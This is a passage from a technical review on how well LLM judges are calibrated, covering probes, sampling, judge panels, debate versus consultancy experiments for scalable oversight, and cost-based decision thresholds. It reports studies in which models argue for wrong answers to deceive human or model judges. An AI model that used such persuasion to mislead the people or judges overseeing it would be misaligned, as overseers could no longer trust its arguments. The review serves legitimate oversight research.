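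The mean also improved the Brier score, from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama-3.1-8B. Better calibration can't explain all of the improvement. Comparing the most likely scores allows only three outcomes (A wins, B wins or a tie), so the accuracy and tie rate determine how much recalibration could help. Ideal recalibration would lower the two Brier scores only to about 0.111 and 0.175. The mean must therefore improve resolution by at least about 0.01 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Llama. It may also be better calibrated, but Wang and colleagues report only the total score.

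Written reasoning can remove much of this information. When the judge had to reason in writing before its verdict, its probabilities became more concentrated in every setting for which Wang and colleagues report the spread. For GPT-4o choosing directly between two answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge has already written an argument for its verdict by the time it gives one, so the token probability mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from that argument, which may be wrong.

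When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. Small models asked to choose directly were a clear exception. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark when it gave no explanation. Leaving out the reasoning is also less practical now that many judges are reasoning models, because much of their accuracy comes from reasoning.

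### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is the voting method that Tian and colleagues used on JudgeBench. It needs only the judge's text output. The share of votes for an answer is its probability, so eight votes out of ten for A give A a probability of 0.8.

For a judge that writes only a verdict, the share of repeated votes is a noisy estimate of the token probability. If that probability is 0.8, using the share of ten votes instead adds 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016 to the expected Brier score. The share also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 0.7, a verdict with a token probability of 0.70 appears about 77% of the time, and at zero every vote is the same. Sampling such a judge makes sense only when the provider hides the token probabilities.

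Repeated sampling is more useful when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because each run can produce a different argument. Suppose 70% of a judge's arguments lead to A and 30% to B, and the judge is nearly certain of its verdict once it has written the argument. The token probability of A in any one run will be close to 0 or 1, while A's share of the votes across many runs will be around 0.7. However, agreement between runs only measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will show full agreement on a wrong verdict.

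Radharapu and colleagues sampled eight judges repeatedly and got the best calibration for most of them with ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. Further runs tended to make the judges overconfident. Even at the best setting, runs on JudgeBench agreed too often for the Llama judges and too rarely for the Qwen judges, so a correction fitted to one family would make the other's calibration worse.

### Linear probes

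As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

confidence = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, and w and b come from fitting the probe to labelled verdicts. The judge itself doesn't change.

Radharapu and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each judge. The probe's output, limited to between 0 and 1, was its confidence that the judge's verdict was right, and they trained it by minimising the Brier score. Its input was the judge's middle-layer activation at the last token, after the judge had written its reasoning and verdict. They also prompted the judge to mention any doubts in its reasoning, so the probe could use those too.

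The probes were trained on 4,000 comparisons from a dataset called PPE. Half had labels from human preferences, and half had objectively correct answers in subjects such as maths, science and coding. The judges were Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, versions of these three fine-tuned for judging (called J1), Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes were tested on the rest of PPE and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

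The figures below are averages over the eight judges, with the Kuiper statistic before the slash and ECE after it. Lower is better for both.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 58% to 79% by subject | 0.145 / 0.140 | 0.177 / 0.174 | 0.039 / 0.055 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63% | 0.168 / 0.162 | 0.195 / 0.191 | 0.062 / 0.078 |
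| JudgeBench | 67% | 0.159 / 0.154 | 0.174 / 0.190 | 0.067 / 0.089 |
| RewardBench | 86% | 0.038 / 0.041 | 0.085 / 0.090 | 0.111 / 0.132 |

The probe did best on three of the four sets and used about a tenth as much compute as sampling. Some individual judges were exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, had a lower ECE on JudgeBench with ten samples (0.100) than with the probe (0.126).

### The reversal on RewardBench

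On RewardBench, the probe was the worst method and stated confidence was the best. This table shows why, using the judge J1-Llama-8B as an example. Its average confidences are estimated from its accuracy and ECE, assuming that its calibration errors on each benchmark all go in the same direction.

| J1-Llama-8B | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 84% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.263 | 0.007 |
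| Average stated confidence | about 81% | about 84% |
| ECE of the probe | 0.135 | 0.190 |
| Average confidence from the probe | about 68% | about 65% |

The judge's stated confidence was almost the same on both benchmarks, so it matched the judge's accuracy only on the easier one.

The probe's average confidence also hardly changed, but it stayed at a different level, near 60%. A probe fitted with the Brier score matches the average accuracy in its training data, and this judge was right on about 60% of the PPE questions used for training. The probe was therefore overconfident on JudgeBench, where the judge was less accurate than on PPE, and underconfident on RewardBench, where the judge was more accurate. Ignoring the hidden state and always giving a confidence of 0.60 would have resulted in an ECE of about 0.05 on JudgeBench and 0.24 on RewardBench.

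Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this suits safety-critical uses. But the probes are conservative only when the new cases are easier than the training data, and they can be overconfident when the cases are harder.

Another of their experiments, which trained probes with log loss for three of the judges, fits this explanation. These probes had a lower ECE than the Brier-trained ones on RewardBench (0.065 to 0.096, against 0.120 to 0.191) but a higher one on JudgeBench (0.153 to 0.218, against 0.062 to 0.146). We would expect this if the log-loss probes simply gave higher probabilities everywhere.

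### Does the probe add resolution?

Radharapu and colleagues also measured AUROC on JudgeBench, using the confidence in each judge's own verdict. These are averages over the seven judges they report:

| Source of confidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.525 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 |
| Disagreement between samples (semantic entropy) | 0.607 |
| Probe | 0.616 |

The probe's AUROC is only 0.012 higher than that of stated confidence. With 620 pairs, each judge's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than most of the differences between the two methods. The probe reduced average ECE on JudgeBench by more than 40%, so its benefit was mostly better reliability. Radharapu and colleagues don't report its Brier score or resolution, so the exact split between reliability and resolution is unknown. Token probabilities were close to useless for these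 judges, all of which reasoned before giving their verdicts.

The comparison also favours the probe because it used 4,000 labels and the other methods used none. Fitting a recalibration map to stated confidence with the same labels would have lowered the ECE of stated confidence too. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the probe's improvement came from the hidden states rather than the labels.

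Probes can differ in calibration even when they rank cases equally well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared several probe designs on a model that forecasts events. Probes that used attention to combine hidden states were persistently overconfident, while probes based on the states' covariance separated right from wrong forecasts just as well and were far better calibrated. Probes read at the end of the prompt, before the model does any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. This is much higher than on JudgeBench, so the weaker results there may be due to the judges or the task rather than to probing in general.

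A probe can't learn to recognise uncertainty from questions that the model has memorised or can answer too easily, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, so its training data must include enough wrong answers. Training the probe to predict how much the model's own samples would disagree avoids the need for an answer key. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a way to get a sampling-based measure from a single run. Such a probe would still miss errors that the model makes consistently.

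### Panels of judges

A panel gives the same case to several judges and combines their verdicts. If the judges' errors are independent, a judge with accuracy a multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by a/(1 − a). Starting from even odds, two judges with accuracies of 80% and 70% who both choose A give odds of 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, or a probability of 0.90. If the second judge chooses B instead, the odds for A are 4/2.33 = 1.7, or a probability of 0.63. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the formula counts its vote for one answer as evidence for the other.

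In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that correlated errors made a panel of nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones. If nine judges with 70% accuracy all chose A, the formula would give a probability of 0.9995, but two independent votes would justify only 0.84. The best single judge in that study was more accurate than the whole panel, and established methods of combining votes didn't make up for the correlation.

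With enough labels, a developer can learn how much to trust each combination of verdicts. Li proves that with ideal calibration, adding a judge can't make the expected Brier score or log loss worse. Adding judges therefore can't lower a panel's potential resolution. But each new judge also makes it harder to learn how much to trust each combination.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, measured this cost with seven judges. One approach was a joint table, which estimates a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. Seven judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 128 patterns, and allowing ties raises that to 2,187. The other approach was a simple combination, such as a weighted vote, with only a few numbers to fit. The simple combinations had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 tests, and the difference was statistically clear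 in 11. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Benchmark | Labels used for fitting | Simple combination | Joint table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 20 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.186 | 0.203 |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 50 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.232 | 0.233 |

More labels helped most on LLMBar. On Arena100K, the best result was only slightly better than 0.25, the score for always giving a probability of 0.5. The label counts also understate the total number of labels used. On LLMBar, Zhu and colleagues used another 100 labels to rank the judges and 100 more to choose between the fitted combinations.

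The joint table scored better when the meaning of one judge's verdict depended on the others' verdicts. In an artificial task where the answer depended on six verdicts together, its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the labels came to cover every pattern of verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found little sign of such interactions in the real benchmarks. They don't split their total scores into reliability and resolution, so their results don't show which of the two explains why the simple combinations scored better.

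Li's experiments appear to support keeping every judge, but the figures are hard to trust. After recalibration, the full panel of 38 judges on JudgeBench had a log loss of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate judges. In one test, rescaling the panel's single combined score raised its accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, and the most flexible recalibration maps reached a log loss of 0.001, the lowest value that Li's clipping allows. This would happen if every correct answer had the same label, because a map could then score perfectly by always giving that label.

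The results without recalibration don't have this problem, and they show the effect of treating correlated judges as independent. A formula that made this assumption and weighted all 38 judges by their accuracy was right more often than a simple majority vote (73.9% against 70.4%). But its probabilities were too extreme, so its Brier score was worse than that of the plain share of votes (0.229 against 0.193).

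## How calibrated have judges been in debate and consultancy experiments?

In debate and consultancy, a judge gives a probability after reading arguments from people or models trying to persuade it. A good argument for a wrong answer can make the judge confident in that answer, and accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judge was. Few experiments have scored judges' probabilities, and most of the judges in them were people. Judges were generally better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, but in two of the three main studies they were overconfident when they were most certain.

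### Debates between people

The most detailed measurements come from Michael and colleagues, who ran 413 debates and consultancies about short stories that the judge had not read. Nineteen people, most of them university debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. Each judge's score for a session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is log loss with its sign reversed, measured in bits, so judges did best by reporting what they believed. The screen showed them the score they would get if either answer turned out to be correct, and a leaderboard ranked them by their averages. Their pay didn't depend on it.

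The second term gave judges a reason to stop, because another round raised a judge's expected score only if the judge expected to gain more than 0.05 bits from it. A judge who is 95% sure has 0.29 bits of uncertainty left, so another round could still raise the expected score. At 99.5%, less than 0.05 bits remain, so another round can't raise it. An overconfident judge therefore stops too early as well as scoring badly.

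Judges probably ended some human debates too early. Those who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds.

People judged all the sessions, but the debaters and consultants were either people or GPT-4:

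| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score | Final ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which beats the average in every condition except human debate. The penalty for continuing, 0.05 per round, explains only part of this. Without the penalty, and using natural logarithms instead of bits, log loss is about 0.52 for human debate, 0.66 for GPT-4 consultancy, 0.70 for GPT-4 debate and 0.72 for human consultancy. Always saying 50% gives 0.693, which is slightly better than the judges of human consultancies did, even though they picked the right answer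 74% of the time.

The calibration curves help explain why. In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they gave an answer a probability above 90%. Below 90%, they were underconfident in human debate but overconfident in human consultancy, where a consultant arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. GPT-4 consultants deceived judges much less often. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough for judges to notice.

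These curves use the judges' probabilities from every round, which gives more data for each bin but includes probabilities they later revised. By this measure, GPT-4 debate had the lowest ECE of the four conditions. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the many judges whose probabilities stayed between 50% and 60%, where calibration was better. A judge who learns nothing and reports that uncertainty is well calibrated, like judge C in the earlier example.

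The difference in final ECE between human debate and human consultancy (0.11 against 0.17) is less certain than the difference in accuracy. When most errors are in the same direction, ECE is about as noisy as accuracy, which here has a standard error of about 0.03 for debate and 0.045 for consultancy. The ECE difference is therefore only slightly larger than its standard error. The conditions also differed in other ways. Michael and colleagues added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, the group of participants changed over the months, and judges learned the correct answer after every session, which gave them a chance to correct their overconfidence.

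### People and a model judging the same transcripts

Human judges were underconfident in a similar experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and each argument was the most persuasive of 16 attempts, as rated by another copy of the model. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

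Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores in debate and interpret this as better calibration. But some of the improvement must come from higher accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge who always stated 88% confidence, and so was right 88% of the time, would have a Brier score of 0.106, while a perfectly calibrated judge who always stated 78% would have a score of 0.172.

In their debates where the judge only read the transcript, rejecting judgments with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the rejected judgments were right about 77% of the time, although the judges had given all of them less than 75%. Confidence was therefore too low in this group, but it still distinguished more accurate judgments from less accurate ones. Pooling several people's judgments and weighting each by its confidence raised accuracy in debate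 to between 95% and 98%.

The underconfidence may partly reflect the answer scale, which ran from 5% to 95%. A judge who was right 98% of the time when completely sure could say only 95%. Judges also couldn't state the near-certainty that hurt scores most in Michael and colleagues' study. Every debate lasted three rounds, so nobody could stop after the opening arguments. The selection of judges may also have removed careless ones.

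Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts, and used its token probabilities for the two answers as its confidence. Unlike the human judges, it was overconfident in every protocol, especially in consultancy. Even its most confident judgments in consultancy were not highly accurate, so a developer could not have made that judge safe by raising the decision threshold.

The model sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. In some of these cases it was more than 98% confident both times, although at least one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. Averaging each answer's probability across the two orders would give about 0.5, which better describes a verdict that depends on the order. Checking for this by swapping the answers requires no labels and only one extra judgment per case.

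The comparison between people and GPT-4-Turbo is limited because the people stated their confidence, while the model's came from token probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model that wasn't trained specifically for this task, unlike the judge that Arnesen and colleagues later trained. Newer models differ widely in how they state confidence, so they may not share GPT-4-Turbo's overconfidence in debate.

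### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the short-story experiments started with almost no opinion. In Michael and colleagues' study, 91% of the initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a topic on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims about the disease. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

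| Prior view and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average shift in confidence towards the truth | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +15.3 | 24.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −12.6 | 38.3% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +14.6 | 28.2% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +6.9 | 34.8% |

Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream views. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of them still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. Sceptics changed their answers in similar ways under both protocols.

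Judges' confidence also changed when they kept their answers. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after became 20.0 points more confident with consultancy and 9.9 points more confident with debate. Among sceptics, the two methods differed clearly only for judges who were right both times, who gained 16.7 points of confidence from debate and 10.4 from consultancy.

These results suggest debate protects mainstream judges more than sceptical ones, but the evidence for that difference is weak. In a model that accounted for repeated sessions by the same person, the interaction between prior view and protocol had a p-value of 0.13. The table's measure of confidence shifts also rewards exaggeration, as the linear score discussed earlier does.

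Judges also had better Brier scores, which don't reward exaggeration, after debate (0.231) than after consultancy (0.335), where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the consultancy judges did. Judges were overconfident after both protocols, most of all when their confidence was above 80%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) extended this design to 507 people and to subjects that few of them knew, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting gave the best result,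 65.3%.

Results were mixed for model judges. When the researchers didn't assign the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). These models could already answer most of the questions, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than that of the human judges.

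Carro and colleagues asked people how confident they were before and after a debate. People who were highly confident afterward were more often right, and those who began with low confidence benefited more from the debate. This shows that confidence was informative, but not that it was calibrated. Each person judged only one debate, which prevents one debate from influencing the next but means the data can show calibration for the group, not for individuals.

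Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss a case before deciding. In panels of similar judges, a judge who alone held the correct belief gave in to the majority more often than a judge who alone held a false belief, even when the correct judge had been the more confident of the two. The effect reversed in panels of different kinds of judges.

### Studies that score only verdicts

Most debate experiments with model judges measure only the judges' verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tested four judge models on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant. They asked the judges for the number of the chosen answer but not for a probability, and they had no access to token probabilities for Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge. They scored accuracy and did not report calibration.

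Debate generally beat consultancy by that measure when the researchers assigned the sides. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. In open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own choice, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In open debate, they noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

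Probabilities would have made the result on open consultancy easier to interpret. On the text tasks without an article, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge that always gave the consultant's choice a probability of 0.84 would be perfectly calibrated but would never notice an error. A second judge that also always agreed with the consultant, but gave 0.9 to right choices and 0.6 to wrong ones, would have the same verdicts and accuracy and be far more useful.

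Elasky and colleagues used a different form of debate, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic can agree or disagree with it. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its answer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 |
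| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judges in the other two pairings mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later rebuttals.

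In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the critic added information, because judges that had only become stricter would also have rejected more right answers.

Verdicts don't show how much the judge's probability changed. Suppose debate makes a judge reject a wrong answer that it would otherwise have accepted. If its probability that the answer is correct fell from 0.52 to 0.48, the Brier score for that answer improves by only 0.04. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, the improvement is 0.90. Macro-F1 rises by the same amount in both cases. A developer who accepts only answers above 0.9 would gain nothing from the first change, since they would already have rejected the answer at 0.52.

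Verdicts also depend on how much evidence a judge demands before rejecting an answer, which the prompt can influence. The original prompt told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, distrust the proposer's defence, and work through an example. When Elasky and colleagues removed all these instructions for the first pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy and from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate, which halved debate's advantage to 0.073.

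It's unclear how much of that change came from better reasoning and how much from a different standard of proof. If the judge had given probabilities, the researchers could have compared both prompts and both protocols at the same decision threshold, or used a proper scoring rule, which covers all thresholds. They could then have used reliability and resolution to tell whether the critic gave the judge new information or only corrected its tendency to believe the proposer. A recalibration map could correct that tendency without a critic.

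*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also does not measure how well calibrated its judges are. It tests a newer protocol in which two models look for the specific point on which they disagree, and either can change its answer. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions with this protocol, against 49.2% after ordinary debate. The paper addresses calibration only in the two models that advise the judge. Its proof that the protocol helps weak judges assumes that both models are reasonably calibrated, because a model that is too confident in a wrong answer won't change it.

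### Debaters become more confident as they argue

Debating models may not meet that assumption. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. One side has to lose, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100.

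The models' average confidence that they would win began at 72.9% and rose to 77.7% and then 83.3%, although each model had read its opponent's case by the second speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident that they would win. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

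Prasad and Nguyen measured debaters' confidence in winning, and they used policy questions, which have no answer key, so their results aren't direct evidence about judges or factual disputes. The ten models they tested are also well behind current ones. Both sides grew more confident during the debates, including the side that was going to lose, so how sure a debater sounded would have given a judge very little evidence about which side was right.

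### Comparing results across studies

An ECE of 0.11 from one study can't be compared directly with a Brier score of 0.231 from another, because the Brier score also measures things other than calibration. Neither can be converted to macro-F1. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* proposes another measure, the agent score difference, which compares the judge's belief in a truthful agent with its belief in a lying one.

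 That benchmark, published in 2025, has judges report probabilities, so its data could be used to score calibration as well.

For two of the studies, we can use the same baseline as for ConfidenceBench, the score a judge would get by always stating the overall accuracy as its confidence. The log losses below are the estimates for Michael and colleagues' four conditions, and the Brier scores are from Rahman and colleagues.

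| Sessions | Measure | Judges' score | Score from always stating their accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, human debate | Log loss | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Short stories, human consultancy | Log loss | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Short stories, GPT-4 debate | Log loss | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Short stories, GPT-4 consultancy | Log loss | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | Brier score | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
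| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | Brier score | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

The judges did worse than the fixed confidence in every row, so miscalibration hurt their scores more than being surer of some verdicts than others helped. This shortfall was smaller in debate than in consultancy when people argued about the stories and when GPT-4o argued about COVID-19, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain debate's better scores there. On the COVID-19 claims, the difference in accuracy explains only about 0.03 of the 0.104 gap in Brier scores. When GPT-4 argued about the stories, the shortfall was no smaller in debate. The sizes of these differences can be compared only between rows that use the same measure.

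Different answer scales complicate even this comparison. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for each of two answers, so a judge's confidence in the preferred answer could not be below 50%. Rahman and colleagues asked for a verdict and then a confidence from 0 to 100, as did Carro and colleagues. On that scale, a low number can simply mean "not sure". If a judge chooses "true" with a confidence of 30, treating this as a 30% chance of being right implies that the judge thinks "false" is more likely. Treating it as a probability just above 50% would give a different Brier score for the same opinion.

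## When can better calibration change a decision?

Better calibration changes a decision to accept or reject an answer only if it moves the answer's probability across the decision threshold. The right threshold depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule for classifiers, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

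### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 9, rejecting a right one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it costs 9(1 − p) on average and rejecting it costs p. Accepting is cheaper when 9(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.9. If accepting a wrong answer costs a and rejecting a right one costs r, the threshold is

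a / (a + r),

so only the ratio of the two costs matters.

These are the costs per answer for the four example judges, each of which assesses 100 answers, 50 of them correct:

| Judge | Costs 9 and 1 (threshold 0.9) | Costs 3 and 1 (threshold 0.75) | Costs 1 and 1 (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (0.99 or 0.01) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| R (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| G (0.95, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
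| C (always 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 9 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one, E accepts the 50 answers it rates 0.99, ten of which are wrong, and rejects ten right answers, for penalties of 90 and 10. Recalibrating E into R halves the total, but only because R never reaches 0.9 and so rejects everything. C also rejects everything, so R does no better than a judge with no information. G does better because it can pick out 20 answers of which 19 are correct. That further gain comes from resolution, which recalibration can't provide.

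When both kinds of error are equally bad, E, R and G each make 20 errors. Recalibrating E also changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.75, because 0.99 and 0.8 are both above it.

Calibration matters more when a person can review an answer. Suppose a review costs 0.25 and always finds the truth, and the other costs are still 9 and 1. Review then has the lowest expected cost for any probability between 0.25 and about 0.97. R sends its 0.8 group for review and rejects the rest, at a cost of 0.225 per answer. C sends every answer for review, at a cost of 0.25, and G's cost is 0.21. E's cost is still 1.00 because it never gives a probability in that range. Recalibration therefore removes more than three-quarters of E's cost and now makes it slightly better than C.

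*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to legal cases and points out that sending a case to a person doesn't always improve the decision. If reviewers make mistakes, the expected loss from those mistakes has to be added to the cost of a review.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study a model that can either act on its own prediction or hand the case to a person. If an error is four times as bad as a handover, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. They prove that expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in the model's probabilities. A model that overstates every probability by 0.1 acts as if the threshold were 0.65. But this bias does harm only if some cases fall between the two thresholds. R could report 0.89 instead of 0.8 and still make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.9.

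They also show why a developer shouldn't leave the threshold to the model. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, without giving any costs, and asked whether to act on it or hand the decision over. GPT-5-mini handed over half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. These models were predicting human decisions, such as loan approvals, rather than judging answers. But a judge that replies only "accept" or "escalate" also applies some threshold, and the developer doesn't know what it is.

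A model's average confidence can be close to its average accuracy even when its confidence is far off under specific conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were too low by as much as 38 percentage points under some conditions and too high by as much as 27 under others.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The two most common recalibration maps work on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

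new log-odds = log-odds / T.

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases. For E, this T changes 0.99 to 0.8. The log-odds of 0.99 are ln 99 = 4.595 and those of 0.8 are ln 4 = 1.386, so T is 4.595/1.386, or about 3.31. The same T changes 0.01 to 0.2.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so it never moves a probability across 0.5. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, the threshold for accepting is 0.5, and temperature scaling can't change any decision.

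Platt scaling adds a shift:

new log-odds = a × log-odds + b.

The shift in Platt scaling can move probabilities across 0.5. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are correct, and E still gives 0.99 to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It then gives 0.99 to 74 answers, of which 72 are correct, and 0.01 to 26, of which 18 are correct. Temperature scaling still produces 0.8 and 0.2, because E's verdicts are still right 80% of the time. Platt scaling with a = 0.302 and b = 2.197 produces 0.97 and 0.69, which match the share of correct answers in each group. At a threshold of 0.5, the temperature-scaled judge makes 20 mistakes, while the Platt-scaled judge accepts all 100 answers and makes 10.

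The shift can also do harm if the labels come from different tasks. In Afrin and Shihab's test, Platt scaling pushed many scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5 and raised the average cost of decisions from 0.507 to 0.728. Small samples can produce a nearly flat map. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on about 24 labelled answers, and a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope a below 0.01. Such a map gives almost every answer the same probability, so a fixed threshold accepts nearly all of them or nearly none.

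### When recalibration changes nothing

If a system picks the answer with the highest probability, a strictly increasing map can't change its choice, because the order stays the same.

Recalibration usually doesn't change which cases get reviewed when reviewers check a fixed share, such as the 10% with the least confident verdicts. Temperature scaling preserves the order of confidence because it divides all the log-odds by the same number, but Platt scaling may not. Suppose a judge gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.2, so its confidence in its verdicts is 0.9 and 0.8. If Platt scaling subtracts 1 from the log-odds (a = 1, b = −1), the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.08, and the confidence becomes 0.77 and 0.92. Reviewers would now check the first answer before the second.

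Recalibration also adds nothing if the developer has already tuned the threshold on labelled data from the same task. A strictly increasing recalibration map moves the best threshold along with the probabilities, so the system accepts the same cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tunes its threshold this way for content moderation, with a review cost based on the reviewers' time and hourly pay. For E, with costs of 9 and 1, tuning would lead the developer to reject everything, because that has the lowest cost. That cost is 0.50, the same as after recalibration with a threshold of 0.9.

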